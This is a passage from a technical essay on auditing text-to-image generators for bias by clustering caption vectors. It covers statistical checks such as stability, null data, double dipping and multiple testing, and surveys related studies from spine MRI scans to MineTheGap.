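If a model mixes two concepts for some caption, the caption's vector should lie between the two clusters. But an outlier can also be far from both in some unrelated direction. To tell these apart, let μ_A and μ_B be the average vectors of the two clusters and h the vector of the outlier. Its position along the line from A to B is

t = (h − μ_A) · (μ_B − μ_A) / ‖μ_B − μ_A‖²

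where 0 is the centre of A and 1 is the centre of B. The auditor also needs its distance from that line. Suppose the centres are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and ordinary captions lie about 2 away from the line. Captions at (5, 1) and (5, 20) both have t = 0.5, but only the one at (5, 1) looks like a mixture. The one at (5, 20) is unusual in a way that has nothing to do with the difference between A and B.

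Even a vector that lies halfway between two clusters may only reflect the caption's wording. If a caption describes soup served beside a salad, its vector should lie between the soups and the salads, because the caption asks for both. A caption that mentions only soup is more interesting if its vector still lies halfway to the salads.

An outlier may point to a bias by contrast, but it isn't a bias in itself, because it is one caption and not a systematic association. Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws nearly all engineers as men, so a caption about a female engineer could well be the outlier in a collection of engineer prompts, even though the bias lies in how the model handles all the others. It therefore makes sense to ask what the captions in the middle of the cluster share that the outlier lacks.

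### Other reasons why a caption stands apart

Before attributing an outlier to the model's associations, an auditor has to rule out simpler explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or overlong caption | Rewrite it in plain words with the same content | The new version joins a cluster |
| A single seed | Rank the outliers again under other seeds | The caption is an outlier under only one or two |
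| Rare dish | Add several dozen varied captions for the dish | They form a cluster that includes the original |

Odd captions are probably more common in the LAION sample than in the food collection, because captions from the web can contain product codes, several languages or long lists of keywords. Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder also processes at most 77 tokens, so the end of a very long caption never reaches the image network. This should rarely affect the food captions, which are short. An auditor can also compute outlier scores from text vectors alone. If a caption ranks equally high there, its wording is enough to explain why it is an outlier.

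The seed needs checking because a caption may produce an unusual layout only with a particular starting noise. In their gender test, Zeng and colleagues average out traits that appear under only some seeds and treat consistent traits as learned associations. An auditor can do much the same by counting how many seeds put a caption in the top 1% of outliers. If the ranking depended only on chance, about three of the 24,700 food captions would be in the top 1% under at least three of ten seeds, and almost certainly none would be under five or more.

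Rare dishes are a problem mainly in general collections. A dish may appear only once among half a million web captions, and a single caption can't form a cluster. Adding captions that mention the dish tests whether it is an outlier only because it is rare in the collection. The dish may also have been rare in the model's training data, and if so, the model may draw it badly. That would show a gap in what the model learned, not necessarily an association. Asking people who know the dish to identify it in generated pictures would help to distinguish a gap from an association.

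### Has anyone checked outliers against the pictures?

Zeng and colleagues propose their interpretation of outliers when describing their method, but they don't examine any outliers in their results for the food or web captions. They also don't report testing whether outlying captions lead to unusual pictures or reveal a bias. The outlier experiments by Ghosh and colleagues and by Bergam and colleagues didn't use vectors from an image generator, so they can't provide this evidence.

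To test whether outliers help find the model's mistakes, an auditor could take 100 outlying captions that pass the checks in the table and match each with a caption from the middle of a cluster, for the same dish and of similar length. The auditor would generate a picture from each caption and ask people who don't know which group it came from whether it blends two dishes or leaves out something the caption mentions. If 30 of the outliers' pictures and 15 of the others had such faults, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and outliers would be a useful guide to where the model makes mistakes. To establish a bias, the auditor would still have to name an association that the outliers suggest, write new prompts that don't specify it, and count how often it appears in the pictures.

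## How can a real grouping be told from an artefact?

An audit of food captions can easily return 150 clusters, too many to follow up with new images. The auditor should start with checks that need only the captions and their vectors, then generate images for the clusters that pass.

### Repeating the clustering

A real grouping should reappear when the auditor changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the image generator's seed, the sample of captions, HDBSCAN's settings, or whether the vectors are centred. Changing t-SNE's perplexity or starting positions only tests whether the t-SNE map is stable, unless the auditor ran HDBSCAN on the map. Rerunning HDBSCAN on the same vectors with the same settings gives no further evidence, because the algorithm has no random step.

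Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) combine several of these changes in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*. They draw two random subsamples, prepare each in a randomly chosen way, cluster both, and compare the results on the points the subsamples share. The average agreement over many rounds measures how stable the clustering is.

The usual measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which scikit-learn's *adjusted_rand_score* defines as

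ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI)

The Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs of captions on which two clusterings agree, either because both put the pair in one cluster or because both separate it. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance using the expected RI, which is the average for random clusterings with the same cluster sizes. The adjusted index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for random ones, and it can fall as low as −0.5 when clusterings agree less than chance would predict.

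Suppose one run splits six captions into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another splits them into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Of the 15 pairs of captions, both runs put 4 in the same cluster and 6 in different clusters, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.667. The index expected by chance is 0.507 and the maximum is 1, so the adjusted Rand index is 0.160/0.493, or 0.32.

The adjustment for chance matters most when there are many clusters. Two random clusterings into 150 equal groups agree on about 99% of pairs, because both put nearly every pair in different groups.

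An auditor can leave noise points out of the comparison or treat them as one more cluster. In the handwritten-digit test, this choice changed the index from 0.998 to 0.05, so it's best to report both figures.

A single index for the whole clustering also hides differences between clusters. Chang and colleagues grouped 3,286 stars by chemical composition. Their most stable result, a split into two groups, mostly reproduced the known division between iron-rich and iron-poor stars, so they turned to a less stable result with eight clusters. Two of the eight changed a lot depending on how the data were prepared, and the researchers considered only four robust enough to interpret. With captions too, the most stable clusters are probably obvious ones, such as soups and pies, so choosing settings by overall stability could discard the unexpected clusters that the audit is meant to find.

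The auditor should therefore score each cluster separately. In each rerun, the auditor finds the new cluster that overlaps most with the original one and records J, the same overlap measure used for the caption-only baseline. If the rerun uses a subsample, the auditor computes J over only the captions in that subsample. A square-plate cluster with J above 0.6 in 18 of 20 reruns is much more credible than one with J above 0.6 in only 5.

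Subsampling can make a small cluster disappear if the minimum cluster size stays fixed. In a subsample of 80% of the captions, a cluster of 40 shrinks to about 32. If the minimum cluster size is 35, the cluster disappears even though the grouping hasn't changed. The auditor should reduce the minimum cluster size and minimum samples in the same proportion as the captions.

### When repetition misleads

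*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) tested how much maps change from run to run. It generated up to 1,000 UMAP maps of each of 31 datasets, using default settings. The maps of some datasets changed much more than others. For one dataset, made of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters and outliers differed between runs. An auditor who made only one map of such data might report groups that wouldn't appear in the next run.

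More troublingly, all the maps looked nearly the same when the points came from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which contains no groups. They all showed the same false patches of high and low density because UMAP reproduced that sample's random irregularities in every run. An auditor who saw the same patches in 1,000 maps could easily conclude that they were real.

The paper recommends changing the data as well as the random start. Its method adds a little random noise to the points or draws subsamples, aligns the resulting maps, and places each point at its median position across them. In the paper's experiments, which didn't include t-SNE, adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patches without much effect on map quality. More noise made the maps worse at preserving close neighbours, so this check can also blur small groups that are real.

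A single added point can also hide a real grouping. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two round groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added one point at the mean of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the map. The same happened with 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point.

This happens because in high dimensions the centre is closer to every point than the points are to one another. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the two groups' centres are fairly close together, two points in the same group are about √4,000, or 63, apart, but each is only about √2,000, or 45, from the added point. The added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and it takes much of the affinity that used to hold each group together.

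The same problem can affect HDBSCAN. With minimum samples of 2 or more, the mutual reachability distance between any of the 400 points and the central one is that point's own core distance, the smallest such distance it can have to any point. At every density, the central point therefore connects all the points that still have links. The two groups never separate, and by default HDBSCAN labels every point as noise.

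A bland caption near the mean could have a similar effect. When Bergam and colleagues added 220 points of this kind to their 2,225 BBC articles, the map's silhouette score fell by half. An auditor can remove any captions that dominate the neighbour lists and cluster again. Subsampling also helps, because an 80% subsample leaves out any given caption in about one run in five.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) offers a way to find out why a cluster from the full vectors looks different on the map. It examines the affinities that t-SNE computes before it places any dots. A caption's precision is the share of its affinity that goes to captions in its own cluster. Its recall is the share of the cluster's other captions that count among its neighbours. If both are high but the cluster's dots are scattered, t-SNE placed the dots badly. If precision is low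 but the dots form a tight island, the map shows a separation that isn't in the affinities. The measures take the cluster labels as given, so they can't show whether the clustering is right.

### Running the audit on data without groups

Since an artefact can be stable, the auditor also needs to know how many clusters the same procedure finds when there are none to find. A good test set resembles the real vectors in everything except grouping. Each artificial vector can be a random mixture of the real ones:

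v = μ + Σ g_i (x_i − μ) / √(n − 1)

Here x_i is the vector of caption i, μ is the average of all n vectors, and each g_i is a new random number drawn from the standard normal distribution. The artificial vectors have the same variances and correlations as the real ones, apart from sampling error, but they form a single cloud.

Shuffling each of the 81,920 numbers separately among the captions is simpler than using the mixture formula, but it is a less fair test. Shuffling keeps the variances but destroys the correlations, so the shuffled vectors vary in many more independent directions. Distances between them then become nearly equal and HDBSCAN finds almost no clusters, which makes the clusters in the real data look impressive by comparison.

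The auditor runs the whole procedure on perhaps 20 artificial sets, with the same settings and any reduction step used on the real captions. If the real captions give 150 clusters and no artificial set gives more than 4, chance can't explain most of the 150. If the artificial sets give 60, the number of clusters is weak evidence that the groupings are real, but the auditor can keep only the clusters with a higher stability score σ than any cluster in the artificial sets.

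Zeng and colleagues don't report such a run. The food captions would probably pass it easily, because captions that name 494 dishes are very unlikely to form a single smooth cloud. Passing this test rules out chance as the explanation for a grouping, but ruling out the captions' wording requires the caption-only baseline.

### Testing a difference on the data that produced it

A statistically significant difference between two clusters does not show that the grouping is real, because dividing the data can itself create the difference. Suppose we draw 1,000 numbers from a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then put those above zero in one cluster and those below zero in another. The cluster averages are about 0.8 and −0.8, and they are 42 standard errors apart in an ordinary significance test, even though only our decision to cut at zero separates the groups.

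Testing clusters for differences using the same data that formed them is known as double dipping. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that clustering forces the groups to differ, so a later test may detect only the differences that clustering created. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 points with no groups, split each into three clusters, and tested two of the clusters for a difference. The standard test found significant differences far too often. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) describes the same problem for k-means, which divides points among a chosen number of centres.

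In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) measured how the error depends on how distinct the clusters are. They computed 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters, which should contain the true difference 90% of the time. The intervals contained it only 37% of the time when there were no real groups, 86% when the groups were moderately distinct, and 91% when they were very distinct. The standard test is therefore least reliable for weak clusters, which is where an auditor most needs it.

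The usual way of holding out data does not solve this problem. Gao and colleagues clustered one half of each dataset, assigned each point in the other half to a cluster according to its three nearest neighbours, and tested the difference in the second half only. The results were still badly wrong, because the second half was divided in much the same way as the first. In the bell-curve example, if we draw another 1,000 numbers and cut them at zero, we get the same gap again.

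Held-out captions help test a grouping if the auditor sorts them without using their vectors. For example, the auditor could cluster half of the captions, read them to form a rule such as "mentions a square plate", and apply that rule to the text of the other half. The auditor then checks whether the matching captions lie closer together in H-space than random sets of captions for the same dishes. This fairly tests whether square plates affect the vectors, but it doesn't show that the captions form a separate group, because a feature can move vectors without leaving a gap between them and the rest.

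Chang and colleagues use held-out data to test whether the same groups form twice. They cluster the two parts of the data separately, train a classifier to recognise the first part's clusters, and compare its predictions for the second part with the second part's own clusters. The auditor can also score each cluster this way. But this check can't rule out an arbitrary boundary, since an algorithm that always split a bell curve in the middle would pass.

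A corrected test by Gao and colleagues considers only datasets that would have produced the same clusters, and calculates how often the difference between cluster averages would be at least as large as the one observed if the true averages were equal. Chen and Witten provide a version for k-means, and *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the clustering so that it can test every merge of two groups. An auditor can't simply apply these tests to HDBSCAN, because the corrections depend on how the algorithm forms its clusters. The test by Gao and colleagues also assumes that every number in a vector varies independently and by the same amount, which isn't true of H-space.

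### Allowing for 150 tests

Even a valid test sometimes gives a false alarm. If an auditor tests 150 clusters at a 5% error rate and none of them is real, the expected number of false alarms is 150 × 0.05, or 7.5. A report that covered only the significant clusters would then contain only false findings. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.95%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests. With 150 clusters, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/150, or about 0.00033. The auditor needs at least 2,999 random sets of captions to compare with a cluster to get a p-value that low. The number of tests should also include clusters that the auditor tried and discarded. Twenty combinations of settings with 150 clusters each make 3,000 tests, and we'd expect 150 false alarms from them at an uncorrected threshold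 of 0.05.

Bonferroni correction limits the overall rate of false alarms, but a surprising top result still calls for caution. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one truly high candidate among many ordinary ones, and computed Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for whichever came first. The intervals contained the top candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when an ordinary candidate came first by luck. The correction also doesn't fix double dipping, because it assumes that each separate test is valid.

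A strict threshold can easily miss small clusters because they contain few captions. An auditor can instead use the first half of the captions to choose ten promising clusters, then test only those on the second half. Ten tests at the usual 5% level give an expected 0.5 false alarms, and correcting for them lowers the threshold only to 0.005.

### Testing the name

A cluster can pass all these checks and still have the wrong name, especially if the naming prompt implies that there is a theme. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* prompted Llama 3.3, an open language model, to "capture the essence of the whole list". A model with that instruction will probably name a mixed group too. An auditor can test for this by having the model name random sets of captions, mixing those names with the clusters' names, and asking people how well each name fits its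 captions.

A blind test can check whether a cluster has a theme without using the cluster's name. A judge sees four captions from the cluster and one from outside it, in random order, and has to pick the one that doesn't belong. A judge who guessed would be right 20% of the time, or about 10 times in 50 trials, so 25 correct answers would be strong evidence that the captions share something.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) ran this kind of test on features from sparse autoencoders. People found the odd one out an average of 65% of the time across 56 features. Language models' scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although people usually scored somewhat higher. This is good evidence that a language model can do most of the judging, which helps when there are 150 clusters to check.

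The order and formatting of the items can also distort a language model's judgements. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a language model to judge features of a protein model. The judge was right 28% of the time when the odd one out came first in the list and 40% when it came last. Marks in the text that gave away the answer also raised its score slightly. An auditor should therefore put the odd caption in each position equally often and remove differences in length, punctuation and format.

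The odd caption determines what the test measures. If the square-plate cluster contains mostly Japanese dishes and the odd caption describes a hamburger, the judge can identify it from the food alone. The odd caption should describe a similar dish on a plate of a different shape.

The auditor can test the name itself by asking people whether a new caption fits it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows how to include controls in such a test. Its raters compared 102 texts with examples of a feature, without knowing where each text came from. A fifth of the texts were genuine examples, another fifth belonged to unrelated features, and the rest were the texts being tested. If raters reject the genuine examples or accept the unrelated ones, the auditor can't rely on their other answers.

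Tests on captions can't detect a theme that appears only in the pictures. For instance, captions may have nothing obvious in common as text even though their pictures have similar layouts. If a cluster is stable but its captions fail the test, the auditor can repeat the test with generated images.

Names and groupings that pass such tests can still lead to doubtful claims about bias. In *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*, an automatic system found ten ways of grouping the portraits for each occupation and took the largest group as the direction of a possible bias. Its answers matched the human participants' 72.3% of the time, and at that rate more than a quarter of an audit's automatic findings would conflict with human judgement.

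### Measuring the effect on images

An auditor can test whether a cluster's direction in H-space affects the model's images by adding the cluster's average vector during generation. Zeng and colleagues did this for a few examples, but a convincing test needs a comparison, because adding any large vector may change an image.

The auditor should first subtract the average of all captions from the cluster's average. Otherwise the added vector also contains everything the captions share, including the effects of the seed and food in general. For their gender edits, Zeng and colleagues removed what the two prompts share by subtracting the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the one for "a portrait of a woman", but for the clusters they describe adding the cluster's average itself.

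The comparison vectors should have the same length as the cluster's vector, so that any difference in effect comes from direction. Vectors of independent random numbers are the easiest to produce, but they may point in directions along which captions hardly vary. Such vectors might have no visible effect or just damage the picture, which would make almost any cluster look special. Averages of random sets of captions, centred and scaled to the same length, make a stricter comparison.

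The auditor then takes, say, 100 new prompts that don't mention plates and generates three images from each with the same seed, one with the cluster's vector added, one with a random vector added and one with nothing added. People who don't know how each image was made count the square plates. If they find 60 with the cluster's vector, 12 with the random vectors and 10 with nothing added, the cluster's direction produces square plates. If the random vectors give 50 instead of 12, the experiment is little evidence about the cluster. The auditor should repeat it at several strengths, since a vector that is too weak has no effect and one that is too strong can ruin the picture.

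The auditor supplied the square plates in this experiment, so it still doesn't reveal a bias, such as a tendency to put Japanese food on square plates when the prompt doesn't mention a plate. To measure that tendency, the auditor could generate 25 pictures each of 20 Japanese and 20 Western dishes, using short prompts that name only the dish. Suppose a square plate appears in 40% of the pictures of Japanese dishes and 8% of the pictures of Western ones. The auditor can then shuffle the "Japanese" and "Western" labels among the 40 dishes, as in the test of Asian and Western soups, and see how often a gap of at least 32 percentage points appears.

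The two experiments can give different results. Adding a direction may produce square plates even though the model rarely draws them when the prompt doesn't mention them. The model may also have a strong bias that depends on other parts of the network and barely appears in H-space. The auditor therefore needs the count from ordinary prompts to establish a bias.

### Are clusters discovered or made?

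*On the Philosophy of Unsupervised Learning* (Watson, 2023) treats clustering as a data-driven way to look for natural kinds, which are groupings, such as the chemical elements, that exist whether or not anyone describes them. If clusters of captions were natural kinds, every good clustering method should find roughly the same ones.

The groups may be artefacts of the auditor's choices, since changing the captions, the layer or the measure of distance can change the groups. For example, averaging the vectors over the grid could replace groups based on layout with groups based on content, and both clusterings can be accurate for the distances they use. Reproducing the groups doesn't prove that they are real either. Chang and colleagues found reproducible groups of stars even though astronomers regard the chemical differences between stars as a continuous range.

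Once the captions and the distance measure are fixed, whether the captions form dense regions separated by gaps is a matter of fact, and the artificial data help to show whether chance could have produced those regions. Watson recommends a pragmatic approach based on error statistics, in which we trust a claim when it has passed tests that it would probably have failed if it were false. An auditor can do this without deciding whether "food on square plates" is a natural kind. If the auditor uses the cluster to predict that the model will draw square plates for certain dishes, and new images confirm the prediction, the bias is real even if another method would have divided the captions differently.

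## What have other searches without a list of biases found?

Other researchers have followed up their groupings more fully than Zeng and colleagues did with the square plates. In the clearest case, a medical team found a difference between examination centres through a t-SNE map and could measure it in millimetres.

### A shift in the neck scans

In *Detecting Unforeseen Data Properties with Diffusion Autoencoder Embeddings using Spine MRI data*, Graf, Hunecke and colleagues (2024) studied magnetic resonance images of the neck, chest and lower back of 11,186 people. The scans came from the German National Cohort, a large health study with centres in several cities, and there were too many for anyone to look through for small differences between centres.

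The team trained a diffusion autoencoder on the scans, in which an encoder compresses an image into a vector and a diffusion model rebuilds the image from it. Training needs no labels, because the only goal is an accurate copy. They combined 12 central slices of each scan into one vector and drew a t-SNE map with a perplexity of 50. They coloured the dots by age, sex, height, weight, body region, and the place and year of the scan.

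The neck scans formed unexpected groups that corresponded to where they were taken, while the year made no visible difference. Graf and colleagues had decided in advance to look for traces of place and date, so the search wasn't completely open. But they hadn't specified how the scans might differ, and they couldn't learn this from the map. Scans from one city could be grouped together because the scanner produces brighter images, because the participants are older, or because they lie differently in the machine.

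To find out, the researchers outlined the groups on the map by hand and trained an image classifier to recognise them. They then applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's output. It highlighted the back of the neck. Finally, they averaged 1,000 scans from each group. Averaging blurs what varies between people and keeps what the scans share, so a consistent difference in position becomes easy to see.

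In the Essen group, the whole body lay about 50 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or 43 mm, higher in the image. The staff may have moved people deeper into the scanner than other centres did, or the software may have selected a different field of view. The chest and lower-back scans showed no such shift. Separate groups from Neubrandenburg and Mannheim differed in the position of the neck rest. The Neubrandenburg group contained scans from the second and third years of the study but none from the first, which suggests that the set-up there changed.

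The averaged scans are much stronger evidence than the map. The classifier proves little alone, because the researchers trained it on groups they had drawn on the map, and a classifier can learn an arbitrary boundary. But anyone can check the 43 mm shift in the scans without t-SNE. Since the study records the centre for every scan, the team could even have found the shift by averaging the neck scans city by city, though it was the map that showed them this comparison was worth making.

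Graf and colleagues don't report checking scanner records or asking the staff in Essen, so we don't know why the scans differ.

### A trace of sex in the spine

The map also separated men from women. A simple classifier trained on the vectors identified a person's sex correctly 98.8% of the time, although Graf and colleagues say a radiologist wouldn't be confident of doing so from the spine alone. Accuracy was 88.5% with vectors from StyleGAN, an older kind of image generator.

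A few hundred people appeared among the opposite sex: 411 by their chest scans, 347 by their lower-back scans and 211 by their neck scans. The researchers checked for labelling errors and found none. They then counted how often the same person was misplaced in more than one region:

| Regions misplaced | People observed | People expected if regions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 141 | 26.6 |
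| All three | 34 | 0.24 |

Chance can't explain this overlap, so something about these people's scans must be consistent across the spine. The team then trained new classifiers directly on the images and tracked the misplaced group separately. After one pass through the training data, the classifiers were right for 96% to 98% of people overall but only 40% to 70% of this group. Longer training narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team saw the same pattern when they repeated the test with another type of MRI scan.

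This follow-up shows that the problem doesn't depend on t-SNE or the autoencoder. It also identifies the group affected, for whom a classifier trained on such scans will make more mistakes. But Grad-CAM highlighted the whole spine, so the researchers couldn't identify the feature responsible. They suspect normal variation in hormones and growth.

Both findings are about a collection of real scans, whereas an audit of Stable Diffusion examines what a generator adds to a prompt. Graf and colleagues also had the sex and place recorded for every scan. An auditor who has only captions has less information to compare with the groups.

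### Clustering names

Researchers used clustering to list biases in language models' word vectors several years earlier. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, worked with word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on the texts it appears in. They divided first names from US birth records into 12 groups with k-means, and 30,000 common words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations. Within each category, they selected the three words most strongly associated with each group of names. The score for name group i and category j is

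score = (X_i − μ) · (A_ij − A_j)

where X_i is the average vector of the names in the group, μ the average over all groups, A_ij the average of the three selected words and A_j the average of the whole category. The score is high if the names and the words differ from their respective averages in the same direction.

Selecting the best three words guarantees fairly high scores even when names and words are unrelated. To correct for this, Swinger and colleagues applied the same random rotation to all the name vectors but not to the word vectors, which preserves the groups but destroys any real alignment between names and words. They then selected the best words again and recomputed the score, so that selection raises the scores from rotated data too. The p-value is the share of 10,000 such rotations that give a score at least as high as the real one.

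With 12 groups and 64 categories, there are 768 scores to test. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values below 0.05/768, or 0.000065, but the smallest p-value that 10,000 rotations can produce is about 0.0001. The researchers instead used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to 5%. If 100 of the 768 associations pass, the largest p-value among them can be at most 0.05 × 100/768, or 0.0065.

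The name groups reflected race, gender and age. One of the 12 consisted of Israeli names, a group that Swinger and colleagues note few people would think to define in advance for the United States. The algorithm linked one group of names to "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported", and another to "aggravated robbery". The researchers asked US crowd workers which associations match society's stereotypes, and the answers largely agreed with the algorithm's results. *What's in a Name?* (2019) also sorted names from a set of biographies into 12 clusters, some of which were mostly white, mostly Asian or mostly female.

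The search needs a list of names, so it can find only biases that names reveal. An empty result is evidence against only the associations that the groups could have detected, though Swinger and colleagues argue that it is evidence of a lack of bias. A significant score shows that an association exists in the vectors, but not how it affects products that use them.

### Clustering generated portraits

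In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni and colleagues clustered generated portraits. They compared how portraits change when the prompt names a gender or ethnicity with how they change across professions. This avoids assigning each face to a category, but they still chose gender and ethnicity beforehand.

Cohen and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of 40 professions with US employment statistics. For portraits by Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rank correlation between the measured bias and the real gender imbalance was 0.68. This is good agreement, but the statistics describe real workers rather than the people in the pictures. Even a perfect measure of the pictures could have a correlation below 1 if the model exaggerates the imbalance more in some jobs than in others.

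Korada and colleagues went further and clustered pictures whose possible biases are hard to name. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", 20 of 32 pictures showed no people. After the researchers adjusted the model to balance the clusters, that number fell to 16. For "a fantasy creature", balancing raised the share of humanoid figures from 30% to 40%.

These examples suggest that clustering can find a division nobody specified, but the numbers are small. A difference of four pictures out of 32 could easily be due to chance. The method also assumes that clusters should be about equally common, but there is no obvious reason why half of all peaceful moments should include people. Some clusters also had no clear meaning. When the team divided faces more finely, one cluster contained mostly men and another mostly people with Asian features, but two were mixed.

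### Clusters where a classifier fails

An auditor of an image classifier can rank clusters of images by how often the classifier is wrong. *UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) records the vectors from a classifier's second-to-last layer. It merges similar images into larger and larger clusters and chooses the stage with the best silhouette score, keeping clusters of 5 to 100 images. It then flags every cluster where accuracy is below two thirds of the overall accuracy and shows the worst ones first, with Grad-CAM pictures and a similar cluster that the classifier handles well.

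To test the method, they planted a bias by training a smile classifier on photographs of celebrities in which people with black hair smiled more often than others. The classifier was still right 93% of the time. In the top clusters, Grad-CAM highlighted the area around the hair, and other clusters showed mistakes on people wearing hats.

The method also found errors that nobody had planted. One classifier tended to report a cup in images that contained a screen, and a bed in images that contained a teddy bear. These examples are convincing because the researchers could compare the output with a correct answer.

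The ranking has weaknesses, though. If a classifier with 92% accuracy made its mistakes at random, about 5% of clusters with five images would still contain at least two mistakes and fall below the threshold. The last layer also determines the output, so images that are hard to classify will tend to lie together whatever they show. Krishnakumar and colleagues acknowledge that some weak clusters don't reflect a bias, and that the method misses misleading associations that improve accuracy.

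It also needs correct answers for the images. *Classifier-to-Bias* (2025) describes this dependence on labelled data as a general limit of bias searches in classifiers. The problem is harder for image generators, because "a photo of a nurse" has no single correct picture, so there is no error rate to rank the clusters by.

### Having a language model propose the biases

Searches that don't use clustering need another way to come up with biases to test. *OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, which reads a set of captions and proposes biases to check, such as a person's gender when the caption doesn't specify it. The image generator then makes images from the captions, and a vision model answers a multiple-choice question about each image. *OpenBias* measures bias by how far the answers are from an even split.

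The researchers applied this method to three versions of Stable Diffusion and reported biases that earlier work hadn't examined. Their results agreed with human judgement and with methods that use fixed lists. An auditor can use the method on a closed model, since it requires only pictures. It also gives each finding a name and a count, which clusters lack.

But OpenBias still works from a list, the one its language model proposes. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, the caption described a person holding a hot dog. OpenBias proposed checking the person's gender, age and activity, but the generated pictures showed no person. For "A person wears purple and black striped socks", it proposed checking only the colour of the socks and missed that every picture showed only socks. Cohen and colleagues, who have a competing method, chose these examples to show OpenBias's faults, so they don't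 tell us how often it fails.

Equal shares are also a questionable standard for many attributes. If a vision model sorts pictures of a beach into sunny and rainy, a generator would count as unbiased by this standard only if half of its pictures were rainy.

*TIBET* uses a language model to propose biases for each prompt, then tests them with counterfactuals, which are versions of the prompt with one attribute changed. This fits the tests more closely to the prompt, but any bias the language model doesn't propose goes untested.

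### Searching for prompts that expose a bias

An audit can also miss a bias because none of its captions trigger it. Cohen and colleagues' method, MineTheGap, therefore searches for prompts that do. A language model writes 15 short prompts, and the program scores each for bias and keeps the five most biased. The language model then writes two variations of each, five new random prompts are added, and the cycle repeats.

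To score a prompt, the language model writes 15 more specific versions of it. For "a photo of a doctor", these include a female doctor and a doctor in a busy emergency room. The image generator draws 15 pictures from the original prompt, and CLIP measures the similarity S_ij between version i and picture j. The score is

bias = ½ (Q{max_j S_ij} + Q{max_i S_ij}) / average of all S_ij

where Q takes the fourth-smallest of 15 values. The first term is low if some versions have no matching picture, and the second is low if some pictures match no version. A lower score means more bias.

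As a smaller example, suppose there are two versions, "male doctor" and "female doctor", and two pictures. Similarity is 0.3 for a match and 0.2 otherwise, and Q takes the smaller of two values. If one picture shows a man and the other a woman, every version and every picture has a match, so the score is 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. If both show men, "female doctor" has no match, so the first term falls to 0.2. The average similarity stays at 0.25, and the score is 1.0.

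The search found that FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on a field of grass and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up. Across all the prompts it found, the setting was what most often lacked variety. This is useful to know for an audit of H-space, where background biases may be hard to detect.

People mostly agreed with the results. Cohen and colleagues showed participants 40 pairs of picture sets, one from a prompt the search had found and one from a random prompt, and collected 30 answers for each pair. A majority considered the search's pictures less biased in only four pairs. The difference in scores correlated with the votes at 0.71, the highest value among the settings for Q that they compared, so it may slightly overstate the agreement.

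Cohen and colleagues also repeated the test on 40 professions. Their score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the employment statistics, against 0.68 for *Stable Bias* and 0.64 for OpenBias. With so few professions, these differences could easily be due to chance. They chose CLIP because it did best on this test. With the two other models they tried, their score's correlation was only 0.63 and 0.62, lower than both other methods.

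The search relies on a language model to generate possible interpretations of a prompt, and these are sometimes wrong. For "A landmark in daylight", they included "A futuristic cityscape in artificial light". An image generator that correctly draws daylight then gets a lower score for variety. The search can also miss differences that CLIP barely detects.

### Counting objects nobody requested

A simpler approach is to describe each picture and count whatever the prompt didn't mention. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) developed such a method in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested it on four generators, each with two variants that they had deliberately biased.

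They later applied it to 103 generators, as Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Each generator drew 100 random objects three times, and a captioning model described the pictures. One of the measures compares the set X of objects in the prompt with the set Y of objects in the description:

H = 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

averaged over all pictures. If the prompt asks for an apple on a table and the description mentions an apple, a table, a plate and a window, H is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. A second measure captures whether the same unrequested objects keep appearing, and a third how often a classifier fails to recognise the requested object.

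Vice and colleagues conclude that general-purpose generators have become less biased over time, while those tuned for an artistic style are strongly biased. Cohen and colleagues found the opposite trend for general-purpose models. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest of the four they tested, was the least biased, and FLUX.1 Schnell was the most biased. Both results can be right because the studies measure bias differently. A newer generator may follow prompts more closely and add fewer objects, yet produce more uniform pictures.

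Vice and colleagues removed common colour words from the descriptions because these words distorted the results. The counting method therefore can't detect biases towards common colours, such as roses coming out red when the prompt doesn't specify a colour. It also can't detect anything that the captioning model leaves out.

### Switching off internal features

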